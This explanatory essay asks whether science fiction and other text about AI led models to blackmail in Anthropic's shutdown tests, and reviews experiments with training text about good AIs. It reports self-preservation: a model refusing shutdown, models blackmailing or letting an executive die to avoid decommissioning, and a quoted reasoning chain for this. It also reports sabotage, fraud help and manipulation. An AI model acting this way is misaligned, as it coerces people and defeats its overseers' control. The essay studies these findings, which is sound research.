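When a user asked an early version of Anthropic's assistant to consent to a shutdown, it refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the pretraining passages that had contributed most to this answer. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if its training text included a given passage.

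For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the most influential passages were largely science fiction about lifelike machines. In the top passage, from a sequel to *2001*, a crew has to leave HAL behind and one of them suspects that HAL is lonely. The second, however, was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and had no machine in it. The assistant had also given two other alarming answers, a ruthless plan for making paperclips and a declaration that it wanted power. For those answers, nearly all the top passages were articles about the dangers of AI.

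So fiction seems to have mattered most for one answer and non-fiction for two. This conclusion is tentative because Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining text and did not study the effects of post-training. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also found that influence functions, the method Grosse and colleagues used, performed poorly in most settings.

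### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers, which Nolan (2025) describes in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. In the best-known test, an AI agent reads the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and discovers that Kyle Johnson, the executive about to shut it down, is having an affair (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*, 2026). Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

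Johnson is a coerced recruit, like Rachel Holloman in *Eagle Eye*, but he only has to leave the AI running, which is much less than ARIIA asks of Holloman. In a more extreme version, the executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the AI can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models were willing to let him die. Reagle suggests in *Claude is HAL* that the researchers should have named him Dave, after the astronaut in *2001*.

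The test is dramatic partly by design. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The researchers also deliberately made the models choose between failure and harm, and they note that real work usually offers other options. The 96% therefore does not show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The drama may also have affected the result, because a model seems more likely to continue a thriller if the prompt reads like one.

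According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and later models may have seen descriptions of it during pretraining, as Silicon Canals (2026) points out. Models still misbehave in other ways. In case studies Anthropic published in July 2026, models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In the same month, Mythos 5 invented colleagues to pressure a volunteer programmer.

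### Training models on good and bad machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of whether text about AI makes models behave as the text describes. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on an ordinary mix of text and another on a mix with most discussion of AI filtered out, including villains such as HAL. They trained others on the ordinary mix plus a small amount of artificial text in which AIs faced serious choices and behaved either badly or well.

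The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The added text covered the scenarios in the main questions but not those in the held-out questions.

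| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Good AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

Good examples greatly reduced misaligned choices, even on the held-out questions, so the models had not simply memorised answers. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

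The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Guessing would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% only brings the model to the level of chance. The rate did not rise on the held-out questions. After post-training, the model given bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the ordinary mix. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. The clearest sign of harm is that the model given bad examples only at the end of pretraining still did worse than the ordinary model after post-training. All these models are tiny by current standards, and choosing between two given answers is very different from composing a threat.

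The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing. The added text included science fiction, film plots, research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters, and the filter removed both factual and fictional discussion of AI. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues tested stories alone by putting friendly AIs into out-of-copyright fiction, for example giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than text about specific dilemmas. Most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot, and reading about an AI that is kind to Huck may not prepare a model for a decision about shutdown.

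### Why Anthropic blamed pretraining

Anthropic's researchers considered two main explanations for the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it might have come from pretraining and post-training did too little to discourage it. They now think the second explanation is largely right. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence in a technical post, also called *Teaching Claude Why*.

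Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model works on its own and uses tools such as email. When the researchers ran a reduced version of the post-training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. It would presumably have risen if post-training had been rewarding blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar position the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what an AI in such a story would do. In their related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more under another name than as Claude. That fits the idea that post-training had taught good conduct to a character called Claude rather than to AIs in general. But the model still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehavior.

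Next, the researchers tried to change how a model predicted AIs would behave. They took a base model, which has had no post-training, and trained it on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They then gave it generic chat training. The stories did not target blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. Training on a larger collection of documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

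About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health". The AI might set a boundary or stay calm in a difficult conversation while the narrator described its thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

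Other kinds of text also reduced misconduct. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the assistant gives careful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations cut its average misconduct on three tests from 22% to 3% or less. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced such misconduct by training on documents that discuss a model's rules.

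The benefits lasted when Anthropic trained the models further to avoid harm. But Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later training can undo such benefits if it conflicts with the earlier training. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of principles. They then trained it on examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. If 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. If so few later examples can outweigh so much earlier text, the effect of old science fiction on a finished model must depend heavily on its post-training.

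### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. The Next Web made this hypothesis sound like a finding by reporting that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to science fiction. Silicon Canals had also presented science fiction as the proven cause, but withdrew the claim in October. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic blamed a broader category, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include essays, news and forum posts as well as novels.

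The success of the good stories doesn't show where the models learned to behave badly. Neither Anthropic's study nor the one by Tice and colleagues removed only the science fiction and then repeated the test.

The model could also have learned blackmail from text about people. Threats to expose an affair are common in ordinary thrillers, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that human characters can influence an assistant. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, somebody insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater influence than stories about people.

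A character's manner mattered more. The researchers gave helpful characters one verbal quirk and dismissive characters another. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. If ordinary fiction works the same way, a courteous machine such as HAL or STEM could be a worse influence than a Terminator. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the stories were short and artificial, and they influenced a base model much less when mixed with the kind of text used in pretraining.

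The blackmail might also come from reasoning about an instrumental goal. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, a model assigned to serve American interests reasons that it can't do so after its decommissioning, and that the affair gives it the most effective way to prevent the decommissioning. Anthropic's researchers described the blackmail similarly in 2025, writing that models "calculated it as the optimal path". Both explanations could be true, because a model could have learned this reasoning from stories about AI or from essays that predict it.

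To find out how much fiction contributes, researchers would have to vary it separately from non-fiction. They could train four versions of a model: one with all the usual text about rogue AI, one without the fiction, one without the essays, news and forum posts, and one with neither. They would replace the removed text with similar writing about other subjects, so the training text without rogue-AI fiction would still include plenty of thrillers. They would then give all four versions the same post-training and blackmail test. If the blackmail rate fell when they removed the fiction but not when they removed the non-fiction, the popular claim would have good support. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) describes a simpler comparison, between versions of the early language model BERT trained with and without novels, though its subject is what BERT learned about fictional worlds.

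The full experiment would be expensive. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so training four versions three times each would take about 240,000 hours. Models of that size also can't handle the blackmail test. It would be cheaper to further train three copies of a more capable base model on the same incident, written as a short story for one, a news report for another and a forum post for the third. This would show whether the form matters, but not how much each kind of text contributed to the blackmail in 2025.

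### Whether writers should tell different stories

Even if fiction did contribute, novelists wouldn't have to give up rogue machines, because developers decide what to train on and can correct a bad influence themselves. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples to unfiltered text worked much better than removing most discussion of AI. Stories about dangerous machines may also be useful to people as warnings, and developers who don't want their models to learn from them can filter them out.

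Blaming novelists for Claude's bad behavior also shifts responsibility away from Anthropic. Hermann says talk of a manipulative machine has a similar effect. Writers can hardly be at fault for how their work affected Claude if they never agreed to its use in training. IFLScience notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who alleged that it had trained models on their work without permission.

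Some writers may still want to help by publishing stories about good AI, but one novel would make little difference among hundreds of billions of words, and developers can generate thousands of stories to order, as Anthropic did. The disappointing results with Huckleberry Finn's companion suggest that a pleasant AI in the background isn't enough. In the text that worked best for Tice and colleagues, the AI often considers the harmful option before rejecting it. A writer could therefore keep the planned shutdown and the incriminating email, and have the AI decide not to exploit the affair.
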